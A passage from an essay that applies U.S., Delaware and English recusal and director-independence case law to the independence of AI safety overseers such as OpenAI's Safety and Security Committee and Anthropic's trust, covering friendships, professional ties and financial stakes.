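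Kennedy focused on how Benjamin came to sit on the case. Blankenship had a personal stake in the appeal and a "significant and disproportionate influence" on the election. He spent the money after the $50 million verdict, when an appeal was plainly coming. Caperton did not have to prove that the spending won the election or that Blankenship and Benjamin had a deal. Nobody may be the judge in his own case, and Kennedy saw a similar danger when a man "chooses the judge in his own cause" without the other side's consent.

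Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, thought that courts could not administer this test. He listed forty questions that the majority had left open, including how much money is too much, how long a judge's gratitude lasts, and whether a close friendship now counts. He also asked whether a judge who might favour a supporter might also punish someone who paid for his opponent's campaign. Roberts argued that until then the Constitution had required recusal only for financial interests and in certain contempt cases, which left judges with fairly clear limits.

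He also doubted that the facts were as extreme as the majority believed. Benjamin's campaign had controlled only the $1,000, and a group on the other side had spent about $2 million. Roberts worried more that every future motion would accuse a judge of probable bias, and that even groundless accusations would damage confidence in the courts. Justice Antonin Scalia added that lawyers would bill many hours for searching campaign finance records.

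The majority replied that its earlier recusal decisions had raised similar questions without producing a flood of motions, and that most disputes would fall under state codes of conduct, which are stricter than the Constitution. That is a fair answer for courts, where judges can settle Roberts's questions gradually and publish their reasons. His objection has more force against an AI company that adopts only a general promise of impartiality. With no past decisions to consult, the company would answer each question as it arose, when it already knew which answer suited it. A list like the one in section 455(b) would settle the most common cases in advance and leave the general test for unforeseen ties.

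### Opinions formed while doing the job

An overseer who has spent months testing a company's models will have opinions about the company, some of which may be harsh. The same problem arose in *Liteky*, a criminal case. The defendants had spilled human blood on walls and objects at Fort Benning, an army base, to protest American policy in El Salvador. One of them, a Catholic priest named Bourgeois, had been tried by the same judge eight years earlier over another protest. He said the judge had been impatient and hostile at the first trial and should not hear the second.

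The Supreme Court disagreed. Scalia's majority opinion held that views a judge forms from the evidence or events in a case, or in an earlier one, require recusal only if they show "deep-seated favoritism or antagonism that would make fair judgment impossible". A judge who has heard the evidence may rightly think very badly of a defendant. Scalia quoted Judge Jerome Frank, "Impartiality is not gullibility." Rulings against one side almost never require recusal by themselves, because the remedy for a wrong ruling is an appeal.

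Kennedy agreed that the trial judge could stay but thought "impossible" was too demanding a test for recusal. He would have required recusal whenever a judge appeared to hold a hostility or disposition that a fair-minded person could not set aside. Under either test, an AI company could not remove an evaluator just because her last three reports had been critical. The same rule would protect a committee member who had come to trust the company through experience. That is less reassuring, because no outsider can appeal his approval of a model.

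A judge's earlier work becomes a problem when it commits her to a result. In *In re Murchison* (1955), which *Caperton* discusses, a Michigan judge questioned two witnesses in secret as a "one-man grand jury". He charged one with perjury and the other with contempt, then tried and convicted both. The Supreme Court set the convictions aside because someone who has helped to bring a charge can hardly be completely impartial about whether it succeeds. An evaluator who designed a model's safeguards and then had to certify that they worked would have much the same problem, though she would be tempted to approve the safeguards, not to find against them.

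Delaware has also dealt with prejudgment. *A Declaration of Independence* (Seitz, 2023), a lecture by the state's chief justice, describes a dispute at the restaurant chain El Pollo Loco over whether insiders had sold stock just before bad news. The company appointed a special litigation committee to decide whether to pursue the claims. Two of its three members had been on the board at the time of an earlier motion to dismiss the same claims as meritless. A majority of the Delaware Supreme Court found no evidence that the two had taken a substantive part in the decision to file that motion, and accepted their independence. The dissent thought the board must at least have tacitly approved it. A judge who had discussed one side's legal strategy with that side could not have argued that they took no substantive part.

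### The English observer and the Westminster auditor

English courts use a reasonable-observer test settled in a case about an auditor. An auditor's job is closer to an AI evaluator's than a judge's is. John Magill audited the accounts of Westminster City Council in London. The council's Conservative leaders had arranged to sell public housing in marginal wards, expecting the buyers to vote Conservative. Magill found that the council's leader, Dame Shirley Porter, and five others had caused a loss of about £31 million through wilful misconduct and were liable to repay it.

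Magill had discussed his provisional findings at a press conference, and Porter argued that this made him look biased. In the House of Lords' *Porter v Magill* (2001), Lord Hope asked whether a "fair-minded and informed observer" who had considered the facts would see "a real possibility" of bias. According to Mondaq's *The Westminster District Audit Case*, Lord Hope called the press conference an "error of judgment" but did not think it would lead such an observer to see bias as a real possibility. An evaluator who published an alarming interim result about a model could rely on the same reasoning if the company then objected to her writing the final report.

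The House of Lords returned to the imaginary observer in *Helow*, a 2008 asylum case. New Law Journal's *Judiciary bias* (2008) summarised the observer as "neither complacent nor unduly sensitive or suspicious". A court may consider the judge's own statement of what she knew, but nobody may cross-examine her on it. The test also has to work in small professional circles. *When not to sit* (Cooper, 2007) applied it to members of British tribunals, who may appear as witnesses or representatives before colleagues they have sat with.

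This kind of observer would suit AI oversight, where many of the qualified people have met one another. But the observer must also be informed, so somebody would first have to collect and disclose the facts about each overseer's ties.

### Judges and directors compared

In the same lecture, Seitz observed that judges and directors lead rather similar lives. Both have friends, investments and club memberships, and judges depend on lawyers to draft their wills and defend them when they are sued. The law nevertheless treats judges' ties differently from directors' ties.

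| | Federal judges | Delaware directors |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting presumption** | The law presumes honesty, but judges must look for their own conflicts and withdraw unprompted | The law presumes independence, more strongly at listed companies; special litigation committees must prove theirs |
| **Role of appearance** | A reasonable doubt about impartiality is enough | A bad appearance is not enough; the tie must be likely to affect this director's judgment |
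| **Size of stake that matters** | Any ownership in a party, with exceptions such as mutual funds | Only a stake that is material to this director |
| **Result of failure** | Another judge takes the case, and an appeal court may set aside earlier rulings | The stockholder's suit can continue, or a court reviews the deal more strictly; the director usually stays on the board |

The two presumptions in the first row differ in how much they affect a case. Roberts relied on a "presumption of honesty and integrity" in his *Caperton* dissent, but it has little effect once a conflict is on the statutory list, because even an honest judge then has to leave the case. The presumption protecting directors often decides whether a lawsuit goes ahead.

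The last row helps explain the others. When a judge withdraws, the case usually continues with little lost, so the law can remove some judges who would have been fair. A finding that several directors lack independence can expose a company to years of litigation over a deal that was good for everyone. Delaware courts therefore require stronger evidence before making that finding. Seitz added that boards recruit many directors through existing ties, and he saw nothing evil in that. He worried about such ties when directors had to bargain with a controller or decide whether to sue a colleague.

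### Whether the reasons for strictness apply to AI releases

Rules on judicial bias are strict partly because people usually cannot choose their judge or decline to appear, whereas a stockholder who distrusts a board can at least sell the shares. Anyone whom a dangerous AI model might harm is worse off than both, because even people who have never used the model cannot opt out of a cyberattack or an epidemic that it made easier. The case for strictness is therefore at least as strong for the public as it is for people in court. It is much weaker for the company, which usually chose its overseers or agreed to let them in. A company that finds its evaluator too suspicious has less reason to complain than a defendant who finds a judge too suspicious.

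This affects who can waive a conflict. In court, a judge who discloses an apparent conflict can stay on the case only if both sides agree. If an AI company's board accepts an overseer's friendship with the chief executive, only one side has agreed, and that side would gain from a lenient overseer. An attorney general might be able to consent on the public's behalf at OpenAI, whose Foundation is a charity under state supervision. It is harder to say who could do so at Anthropic.

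Another reason for strictness is that courts can usually find a substitute. In *Tumey*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that other officials without Pugh's conflict could have tried the case. The Supreme Court itself has no replacements, as Scalia stressed in 2004 when he declined to withdraw from a case involving his hunting companion, Vice President Dick Cheney. OpenAI's SSC is even smaller, with four members in late 2025, so two recusals would have left only two people to decide on a release.

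The subject matter makes replacement harder. A judge who owns shares in an oil company can sit out that company's cases and still hear hundreds of others, but a committee member with a disqualifying tie to OpenAI would have to withdraw from every decision, because every release she reviews is OpenAI's. The judicial rule therefore works badly if the company applies it to each decision, but much better at appointment, when the company can still choose somebody else. Anthropic's trust has found its trustees outside the AI industry, so the supply of people without close ties to an AI company is not that small. They may know less about AI, though, and would depend more on others to explain the risks.

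If a conflict appears later, the company could bar the member from voting to approve a release but still let her vote to delay one. The public would lose less protection than if she withdrew completely, and a friend of the chief executive is unlikely to block a release as a favour. This would be wrong for a member with money in a rival company, who might gain from a delay.

Judges also need public confidence because, as Kennedy noted in *Caperton*, courts depend on people accepting their rulings. AI companies have a similar need when they cite outside approval to reassure customers and governments. If anything, appearances matter more for their overseers than for judges. Judges usually hear cases in public and publish reasons for important decisions, so a sceptical reader can check the argument even if she distrusts the judge. The SSC's record on stopping releases is confidential, so the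 public has to assess the committee largely by who its members are and whom they know.

But confidence in a review is useful only if it is warranted. A committee with no ties to the company could still approve a dangerous model because it had only two days to read the risk report, and its lack of ties would lead people to trust the approval more than they should.

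## Friendship, colleagues and shared institutions

Most people would find it harder to accuse a friend of misconduct than a stranger, but Delaware judges long gave this little weight. *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (Panchenko, 2005) explained that before 2003 judges generally treated independence as an economic question. They asked whether an interested person could hurt a director financially or control the director's vote. In 1998, for example, a judge held that Walt Disney's directors could fairly consider a lawsuit over the severance pay of its former president, Michael Ovitz, despite their longstanding ties to him.

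Judges have since looked more carefully at the kind of tie a director has, how close it is and how long it has lasted. They also consider what the director could lose by deciding against the friend.

### The Stanford professors who investigated Oracle's directors

In December 2000 the software company Oracle told investors to expect earnings of 12 cents a share for the quarter ending in February. In January, four of its directors sold stock. Larry Ellison, the chief executive, sold more than 29 million shares, 2% of his holding, for over $894 million. Jeffrey Henley, the chief financial officer, sold a million shares. Donald Lucas and Michael Boskin, who were not executives, sold 150,000 each. On 1 March Oracle announced earnings of 10 cents, and its share price fell 21% in a day. Stockholders sued on the company's behalf, alleging that the four had traded on inside information.

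Oracle appointed a special litigation committee of two directors who had joined the board after the trades. Hector Garcia-Molina chaired Stanford University's computer science department, and Joseph Grundfest was a law professor there and a former commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In a thorough investigation, the committee's lawyers interviewed seventy witnesses, and its 1,110-page report recommended dropping the claims. Both men offered to give up their fees of $250 an hour if the court thought the money compromised them.

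The report mentioned that Boskin also taught at Stanford and that Lucas had donated to the university. One of his gifts was $50,000 in stock to the law school after Grundfest gave a speech at his request, about half of which went towards Grundfest's research. The stockholders then obtained documents and testimony that revealed much more:

- Boskin had taught Grundfest in the 1970s, and both were now senior fellows and steering committee members at Stanford's economic policy institute.
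- Lucas chaired the institute's advisory board, and its conference centre bore his name. He had given Stanford $4.1 million of his own money, and a family foundation he chaired had given $11.7 million.
- Ellison's medical foundation had paid or pledged nearly $10 million to Stanford. In the year before the professors joined Oracle's board, he had also discussed a $170 million scholarship programme with the university.

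The committee replied that its two members could recommend suing a donor without risking their jobs, because both had tenure and neither raised funds for Stanford. It added that they had not known about many of the donations, and that Boskin was only one of about 1,700 professors.

Leo Strine, the trial judge in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), accepted that nobody dominated or controlled the two men, but he thought that this was the wrong question. He imagined two wealthy, strong-willed brothers on the same board. No sensible person would let one investigate the other. "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," he wrote, and directors also act out of love, friendship, collegiality and envy. They belong to institutions where some decisions would damage their standing even if they kept their jobs.

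Strine admitted that tenured professors were a harder case than university presidents, who have to raise money. In *Lewis v. Fuqua* (1985), the only member of a special litigation committee was the president of Duke University, and the chief executive he was investigating had pledged $10 million to Duke. The court found that the president was not independent. Grundfest did not have to please donors, but Strine thought a loyal professor would still worry about accusing a donor of a crime after his colleagues had spent years cultivating that donor.

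Strine was concerned that the ties would be on Grundfest's mind, whether they made him lenient or harsh. He did not predict that the professors would be lenient. Grundfest might have been harder on his old teacher than on a stranger, to avoid appearing to do him a favour. The links to Boskin and Lucas were enough to make Strine doubt the committee's independence. The links to Ellison added to the doubt, though they might not have been enough alone. Because the committee had to prove its independence, Strine refused to dismiss the lawsuit.

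Strine did not find bad faith, and saw no sign that either professor had consciously favoured anyone. Their conclusion may have been correct. The lawsuit continued, and in 2004 he ruled for Ellison and Henley without a trial because the stockholders had too little evidence of insider trading. Ellison later settled a parallel case in California by agreeing to give $100 million to charity in Oracle's name, without admitting wrongdoing. The 2003 ruling was about whether stockholders could trust the committee's recommendation at the time, before anyone else had tested the claims.

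The type of decision also mattered to Strine, who thought it was easier to refuse a friend's request than to find that the friend had probably done something seriously wrong. A member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) who votes against a release is refusing a request, which may be awkward but doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. If the committee had to find out whether managers had hidden a bad test result, a member with friends among those managers would be in much the same position as Grundfest, so a friendship that is acceptable for release decisions may be too close for an investigation.

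### Reputation against friendship in *Beam v. Stewart*

Nine months later, the Delaware Supreme Court gave friendship less weight. Monica Beam, a shareholder in the homemaking and media company Martha Stewart Living Omnimedia, alleged that Stewart had damaged the company by illegally selling shares in the drug company ImClone and mishandling the publicity that followed. Beam had not asked the board to sue, so she needed to show that at least three of its six directors could not have considered such a request impartially. Stewart and the company's president were plainly compromised, so Beam had to disqualify one more director.

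Darla Moore was one of the directors whose independence from Martha Stewart was in question. She and Stewart had attended the same wedding reception, *Fortune* had written about their close friendship, and Moore had taken over the board seat of another of Stewart's friends. The trial judge called it "quite a close call" but ruled that Moore was independent. Chief Justice Norman Veasey did not think it was close. In *Beam v. Stewart*, Veasey (2004) held that moving in the same circles, attending the same weddings and calling each other friends were not enough to show that a director lacked independence, even though Stewart controlled 94% of the votes.

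Beam also challenged the independence of Naomi Seligman, who sat on the board of a publisher that was planning an unflattering biography of Stewart. At Stewart's request, Seligman had expressed concern to the publisher's chief executive. Veasey thought this was reasonable for a director of Stewart's company, because the business depended on Stewart's public image. But he accepted that evidence that a director had put a friend's interests first in the past could raise doubts about her independence, as could financial ties, family ties or a particularly close friendship.

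Veasey wrote that to disqualify a director for friendship, a stockholder had to give facts suggesting that the director would rather damage her reputation than lose the friend. He reasoned that outside directors have usually spent decades building a reputation, and that few would endanger it to spare a friend some embarrassment. He distinguished *Oracle* partly on its facts and partly because the committee there had the burden of proof.

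His test is sensible if other people will learn how the director treated the friend. A director who refuses to sue can expect stockholders and a judge to examine the refusal. But an SSC member votes in private, and if she is too generous to a friend, her reputation may never suffer unless the model causes obvious harm. *Beam* is a better guide for embedded evaluators who publish their findings, because other researchers can check their work and will remember a bad report.

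### Fifty years of friendship and a shared airplane

Strine had become chief justice by the time the court decided *Delaware County Employees Retirement Fund v. Sanchez* (Strine, 2015), which concerned a company chairman's old friend who also worked for a business in which the chairman had influence. Strine called the ties in *Beam* a "thin social-circle friendship". He wrote that people drift apart for many reasons, so a friendship that has lasted fifty years is probably important to both friends.

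The director, Alan Jackson, and his brother both worked at an insurance agency that served the Sanchez family's companies. Jackson also earned about $165,000 as a director of one of those companies, which was 30–40% of his income in 2012. Strine inferred that Jackson owed these positions largely to the chairman's trust and affection. He said there was nothing wrong with that, but it gave the court reason to doubt that Jackson could decide impartially whether to sue the chairman.

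The following year, one unusual fact was enough to cast doubt on a director's independence. Executives and directors of Zynga, an online games company, had sold $236.7 million of stock shortly before it announced disappointing results, and a stockholder sued on Zynga's behalf. One of the sellers was Mark Pincus, the controlling stockholder, who owned a small private airplane with another director, Ellen Siminoff, and her husband. The trial judge had not thought that sharing the airplane made Siminoff dependent on Pincus.

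The Delaware Supreme Court reversed by four votes to one, according to Boiron in *Private planes and director independence*. Strine (2016) reasoned in *Sandys v. Pincus* that few families own an airplane together. Sharing one is very expensive and takes careful planning over who will use it and when, so the two families were probably about as close as relatives. The stockholder had described the airplane as a business relationship, which Strine thought missed the point.

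He also doubted the independence of two partners at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. Together, the firm and the partners controlled 9.2% of Zynga. The firm had invested in a company that Pincus's wife co-founded, and had invested in another company alongside a Zynga director who had sold shares. Investors compete to fund successful founders, so the partners had a continuing reason to stay on good terms with Pincus. Zynga's board had not classed the two partners as independent under Nasdaq's rules.

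Judges have applied these rulings unevenly. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Delaware Courts’ Evolving View of Director Independence* (2022) describes a 2018 case in which the judge doubted a director's independence, mainly because a founder had invited the director to join the owners of a professional basketball team. Another judge accepted the independence of a director who had made a documentary about the controlling stockholder, Carl Icahn, though she thought it a closer call. In litigation over BGC Partners, a director's "exceptionally glowing" praise of the controller as a human being was one reason the question of the director's independence went to trial.

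The courts have been more reluctant to find that a director lacks independence because of a chain of friendships. Kraft Heinz stockholders argued that one director was beholden to Warren Buffett, who had walked her down the aisle at her wedding, and that Buffett was in turn beholden to the investors whose conduct the stockholders were challenging. The judge rejected both arguments. In the *Zuckerberg* case, the Delaware Supreme Court also saw no reason to think that Reed Hastings, the founder of Netflix, lacked independence from Mark Zuckerberg just because the two had donated to similar causes.

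Delaware's 2025 amendments have made it harder to use friendship to challenge a director's independence. In *Ayers*, small stakes in the chairman's ice hockey venture did not overcome the heightened presumption of independence. If a listed company's board had found Siminoff independent, a stockholder today would face the same presumption, and a shared airplane might not be enough to overcome it.

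### A justice goes hunting with the vice president

In a March 2004 memorandum, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a holiday with Vice President Dick Cheney did not disqualify him from a case to which Cheney was a party, though one might expect it to under the reasonable-observer test. The environmental group Sierra Club and the conservative group Judicial Watch wanted records from an energy policy group that Cheney had led. Three weeks after the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, Scalia flew to Louisiana on Cheney's government plane to hunt ducks.

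Scalia had arranged Cheney's invitation before the court took the case. The party had about thirteen hunters. Scalia wrote that he and Cheney never shared a hunting blind and did not discuss the lawsuit. He also said he had bought a return ticket for the journey home, so the flight had saved him no money. If people could reasonably think that a justice could be "bought so cheap", he added, the country was in worse trouble than he had imagined.

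Scalia's main argument was that friendship had traditionally not required recusal when a friend was sued over his official conduct, as Cheney was by the Sierra Club. This held however much the result might affect the official's reputation or ambitions. Scalia accepted that a justice should withdraw when the "personal fortune or the personal freedom" of a friend is at issue. He said that many justices had reached the court because they were friends of a president or his senior officials, and he gave examples of earlier justices who had played poker or gone skiing with members of an administration whose cases they were hearing.

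The distinction is useful but too simple. Cheney's political standing could matter as much to him as money, and a friend might want to protect it. It is also unclear why a tradition among justices should determine what an informed outsider would think. Three months later, Scalia joined an opinion that would have given Cheney a more complete victory than the majority did. His view of executive power would be enough to explain that vote, but the doubts about his impartiality made it harder for critics to believe that the vote reflected only his legal views.

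An AI release is usually both an official and a personal matter for a company's leaders. A chief executive who wants to release a model is doing his job, but if he owns a large part of the company, a long delay could also cost him a fortune. Scalia's reasoning would support recusing an overseer who is a close friend of that executive. It would give less support for recusal if the friend were a salaried safety researcher at the same company, who would have much less to lose. If either the executive or the researcher were found to have deliberately misled the overseers, the matter would become personal for that person.

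### What studies of corporate boards have found

Judges infer the effects of friendship from general experience. Strine noted in *Oracle* that neither side had cited any social science research on how people behave in institutions. Some research has appeared since, mostly about executive pay.

In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim studied the boards of Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. They recorded social links between each director and the chief executive, such as a shared university, military service, home region, academic discipline, industry or mutual friend. They classed directors with at least two such links as socially dependent. By the conventional measure, which considers only financial and family ties, 87% of the boards were independent. When social ties were also counted, the figure fell to 62%.

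The socially independent boards paid their chief executives significantly less than boards that were independent only by the conventional measure. They also linked pay more closely to performance and were more likely to replace the chief executive when the company did badly. This suggests that social ties weaken oversight. However, the study did not randomly assign directors to companies, so a powerful chief executive might have obtained both high pay and a board of like-minded people, even if the directors' backgrounds had no effect on his pay. Shared background is also an imperfect sign of a social tie, since two people from the same region who studied the same subject may dislike each other.

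Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate reported similar problems in a larger sample in 2012. They found that powerful chief executives were more likely to add directors they already had ties to, and that such ties were associated with lower company value, particularly where other checks on management were weak. In a 2014 study of audit committees, Liesbeth Bruynseels and Eddy Cardinaels separated friendship from professional acquaintance. When committee members belonged to the same clubs or charities as the chief executive, companies bought less auditing and manipulated their earnings more. Links through earlier work or education did not seem to have these effects.

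Other evidence favours friendly boards in some situations. In a 2015 study of company takeovers, Breno Schmidt looked at buyers whose boards had social ties to the chief executive. Investors reacted better to these companies' takeovers when the chief executive was likely to need advice, and worse when the board's main job was restraint. One explanation is that chief executives tell friends more. An AI overseer's job is mainly restraint, so Schmidt's results count against close friendships with management. But they also suggest that a committee of complete strangers might hear less about what is going wrong.

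None of these researchers studied decisions about dangerous technology. Setting a chief executive's pay is still a fair comparison in one respect, because directors can do the executive a favour at other people's expense. The audit committee study is perhaps the most useful for AI oversight, because nearly every expert in the field has professional acquaintances at AI companies but not all have close friends there.

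### A field in which many people know one another

AI safety research was a tiny field until recently, and some of its early members now hold senior positions at competing companies. In 2017 Paul Christiano and five co-authors published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which showed how to train an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Christiano now sits on the SSC. Two of his co-authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later co-founded Anthropic, and a third, Jan Leike, joined it in 2024. The other two worked at DeepMind, which one of them had co-founded.

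Some ties went well beyond work. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI that came with a board seat for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its public notice that Amodei and Christiano, then both OpenAI researchers, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She later co-founded Anthropic too. The notice shows that a funder's executive director could live with staff he would oversee as a board member, but it is not evidence that anybody made a bad decision.

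An overseer in Karnofsky's position would fail almost any of the tests above. Sharing a household is a closer tie than co-owning an airplane, and the future brother-in-law of a senior researcher could hardly judge that researcher's work as a stranger would. Co-authoring a paper is much weaker evidence that someone lacks independence. If co-authorship alone disqualified people, the companies would lose many of the experts who understand their models, and if friends of friends also counted, almost nobody would be left. The Delaware judge's refusal to follow the chain through Warren Buffett is a good precedent for disregarding such indirect ties.

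Ties to a former teacher may be the hardest to classify. Grundfest had been Boskin's student about twenty-five years earlier and did not socialise with him, but Strine gave the relationship some weight because they had kept in touch and belonged to the same institute. A researcher who has hardly spoken to a company's chief scientist since studying under him is in a different position from a former student who still asks him for advice.

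### Paul Christiano's path to OpenAI's safety committee

One person can accumulate several of these ties. Christiano has worked for OpenAI, helped oversee its main rival, Anthropic, and held a government post concerned with both companies.

| Dates | Position | Link to the SSC's work |
|---|---|---|
| By early 2017 to January 2021 | Researcher at OpenAI, later head of its language-model alignment team | Former colleagues at OpenAI and among Anthropic's founders |
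| From 2021 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit | Its evaluations team became METR in 2023, and METR now assesses OpenAI's models |
| 2023 to April 2024 | One of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Oversight of OpenAI's main rival |
| From April 2024 | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body later renamed | The institute agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models |
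| From September 2026 | Director of the OpenAI Foundation and member of the SSC | |

He returned to OpenAI as a director more than five years after leaving, which is longer than the three years for which Nasdaq's rules exclude a former employee from counting as independent. Under *Beam*, having once worked with some of OpenAI's present staff would not be enough to disqualify him. Under *Oracle*, the company would need more than job titles and dates to show whom he still knew there, how well, and whether any of them had a personal stake in the committee's decisions.

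In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he published his own estimates of that risk. He also said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The statement is some evidence that he is willing to criticise the company in public, but it cannot show how he would vote on a risk report written by an old colleague.

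Christiano's history could also be relevant to how he judges METR's work, since he founded the organisation from which METR grew. If METR's evaluators disagreed with OpenAI's staff about whether a model was safe, the SSC might have to decide whom to believe. Christiano might find METR's work easier to trust, or he might demand more of it because he knows how it is done. Other committee members could reasonably want to know about the connection before they relied on his opinion. But it would be a poor reason to exclude him from the discussion, since he probably understands METR's methods better than they do.

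### Friends at rivals and in the safety community

In *Beam*, Veasey wrote that judges must ask "independent from whom and independent for what purpose?" Christiano's closest documented ties are to people at Anthropic, not OpenAI. A friend at a rival company gives an SSC member little reason to approve a dangerous OpenAI model. If the friendship affects her release decisions at all, it might make her too ready to delay, which could bring Anthropic more customers.

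An unnecessary delay costs OpenAI revenue and makes its customers wait longer for a better product. But the company can usually release the model later, while a catastrophe can't be undone. Friendships at a rival therefore deserve less weight than friendships with OpenAI's managers when the test is meant to protect the public from unsafe releases. An ordinary company board would treat them differently, because its job is to protect the business.

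Those friendships matter more when the committee has to judge the rival itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on severe risks, allowed the company to relax some safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Suppose OpenAI's managers proposed relaxing safeguards because of a new Anthropic model. An SSC member with close friends at Anthropic would have to decide whether Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. She might defend them out of loyalty, or judge them too harshly to prove her impartiality. She should leave that question to her colleagues, even if she could still vote on the rest of the release.

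SSC members may learn confidential information about OpenAI's unreleased models, security weaknesses and launch plans. Even if a member never repeats any of it to a friend at Anthropic, OpenAI's staff may fear that she will and tell the committee less. Clear rules about what she can discuss outside the committee would reduce that fear without requiring her to give up the friendship.

Ties to the wider safety community are easy to confuse with opinions about AI. Believing that advanced AI could kill most people does not make an overseer dependent on everyone who agrees with her, just as supporting similar causes did not make Hastings dependent on Zuckerberg. The public presumably wants an overseer who takes the danger seriously. A company that treated concern about catastrophe as a conflict of interest could remove most of the people likely to stop it.

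Members of the safety community live together, fund one another's work and recommend one another for jobs, and some of them work at the companies. These ties can make an overseer stricter or more lenient, because the staff who write OpenAI's risk reports and design its safeguards are often safety researchers themselves. An SSC member might easily refuse the sales department but struggle to tell a friend of ten years that the tests he designed had missed something important.

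## Direct and indirect financial stakes

Federal judges and Delaware directors follow almost opposite rules on financial stakes. Many of the stakes in AI companies are also indirect, reaching an overseer through an employer, a charity or a donor.

### Any share, or only a share that matters

A federal judge who owns a single share in a party must withdraw from the case. The U.S. Code's definition of a financial interest also includes serving as a party's director or adviser. Judges are supposed to know what they own and to make a reasonable effort to find out what their spouses and the minor children living with them own.

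The recusal rule for judges depends more on the kind of asset than on the amount at risk. Carl Barbier, the judge in the litigation over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, held debentures, a type of corporate bond, in Halliburton and Transocean. According to *Ethics. To recuse or not?*, an appeals court let him stay on the case because the debentures were loans to the companies. One share in either company would have forced him to withdraw. A judge can therefore lend a company a large sum and still hear its case, as long as the outcome could not substantially affect the loan.

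Delaware courts consider both the size of a financial benefit and the director who receives it, as Chancellor William Chandler explained in *Orman v. Cullman* (2002). If the director is on both sides of a deal, any personal benefit counts. Otherwise, the benefit must be significant enough, given her finances, that she probably could not do her duty without being influenced by it. The test concerns the actual director, and the Delaware Supreme Court has declined to replace it with a test of how a "reasonable director" would react.

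The case was about the sale of General Cigar, whose controlling family had negotiated the deal and would stay on to run the business. Joseph Orman, a stockholder, had to raise doubts about six of the eleven directors. Four belonged to the family's group, so he needed two more. Three of the others had financial ties that Chandler treated differently:

- Lufkin had co-founded an investment bank that earned a fee from General Cigar's stock market listing three years earlier. Chandler gave this no weight, because nothing suggested that the sale would bring Lufkin any money.
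- Solomon's firm would receive $3.3 million if the sale went through and nothing if it did not. Chandler thought it would be naive to call that sum immaterial.
- Bernbach had a consulting contract that had paid him $75,000 in 1998. He would keep the contract with or without the sale, so he had no personal interest in the sale itself. But the family could decide whether to renew it, which gave Chandler reason to doubt his independence.

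Orman had cast enough doubt on the two directors he needed, so his main claim went ahead. Chandler was ruling on the complaint alone and had to assume that its facts were true, so Solomon and Bernbach might still have cleared themselves later.

These distinctions can guide how safety overseers are paid. A fee for finished work matters least. An evaluator whose contract comes up for renewal every year is in Bernbach's position, since the company can drop her after a harsh report. An evaluator who earned a bonus when a model launched on time would be in Solomon's position, and no sensible contract would include such a bonus.

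### The same shares in different hands

Suppose an overseer owns 1,200 Anthropic shares, bought at the offering price of $83 for about $100,000. If a long delay to a new model lowers the share price by 10%, she loses about $10,000. That is 2.5% of her wealth if she is a retired academic with $400,000 in total. If she has $50 million, it is 0.02%, and she may not notice the loss.

The table compares her with overseers who have less direct stakes. The partner in the fourth row belongs to a venture capital firm whose fund bought Anthropic stock for $50 million. The stock is now worth $550 million. The firm's partners keep 20% of the fund's profit, and she gets a tenth of that. If the stock falls 10%, the fund's profit falls by $55 million and her share by $1.1 million.

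| Holding | Loss if Anthropic falls 10% | Federal judges' rule | *Orman*'s test of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 shares | $10,000 | Must withdraw | Uncertain for the academic; immaterial for the multimillionaire |
| $500,000 in an index fund with 2% in Anthropic | $1,000 | May stay | Immaterial for most people |
| Spouse owns 1,200 shares | $10,000 | Must withdraw | Depends on the couple's finances |
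| Partner in the venture fund | $1.1 million | Must withdraw | Material unless she is very rich |

A Delaware judge might never consider how large the gain is, because *Orman*, like section 144, excludes gains shared by all stockholders. Applying its test to a safety overseer requires dropping that exclusion.

The academic's $10,000 is hard to classify. For comparison, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Trados Inc. Shareholder Litigation* (2013), the judge found that $2.34 million was material to a chief executive who put his wealth at between $5 million and $10 million. The executive had at first refused to give any figure, and his lawyer then told him to answer no more questions about it. The judge counted this against him. Unlike the rule for judges, a materiality test requires somebody to examine an overseer's finances, which many good candidates would dislike.

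A spouse's shares can create a conflict of interest even for a careful judge. In a case reported by Justia, companies that bought industrial gases sued the sellers, and no complete list of the buyers existed. The judge, Susan Getzendanner, had disclosed her husband's investments in 1984 and 1985. In July 1985 Union Carbide, one of the sellers, pointed out that IBM and Kodak were among the buyers and that her husband owned stock in both. He sold the stock, and an appeals court allowed her to continue. If selling shares could not resolve such a conflict, a company that disliked a judge or an evaluator could stay quiet about a small one and raise it later to have her removed.

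Index funds are exempt because their investors do not choose the shares and usually have very little invested in any one company. The exemption does not cover anyone who helps to manage a fund, such as the venture partner. It suits decisions about one company's model better than decisions that could affect the whole industry. Suppose AI developers and their suppliers made up 40% of the index fund in the table, and a government adviser's recommendation to pause development lowered the price of all their shares by 10%. The adviser would lose $20,000 on her $500,000, twice what the academic lost on her Anthropic shares.

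For shares in the overseen company, the judges' rule is still better. An overseer can sell listed shares in minutes, and nobody then has to judge how much they mattered to her. Corporate lawyers often take the opposite view of ordinary directors. The *Trados* opinion quotes an earlier ruling that calls it "a useful thing" for directors to own a meaningful amount of common stock, because they then want what the stockholders want. An overseer who is supposed to protect the public from a release should not have that incentive.

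### Loyalty to two investors' groups

*Trados* is mainly about dual fiduciaries. Trados made translation software, and several venture capital firms had bought preferred stock that entitled them to be paid before the common stockholders if the company was sold. By 2004 their representatives on the board were looking for a buyer. One of them, Sameer Gandhi of Sequoia, had told his partners that the investment would at best return their capital.

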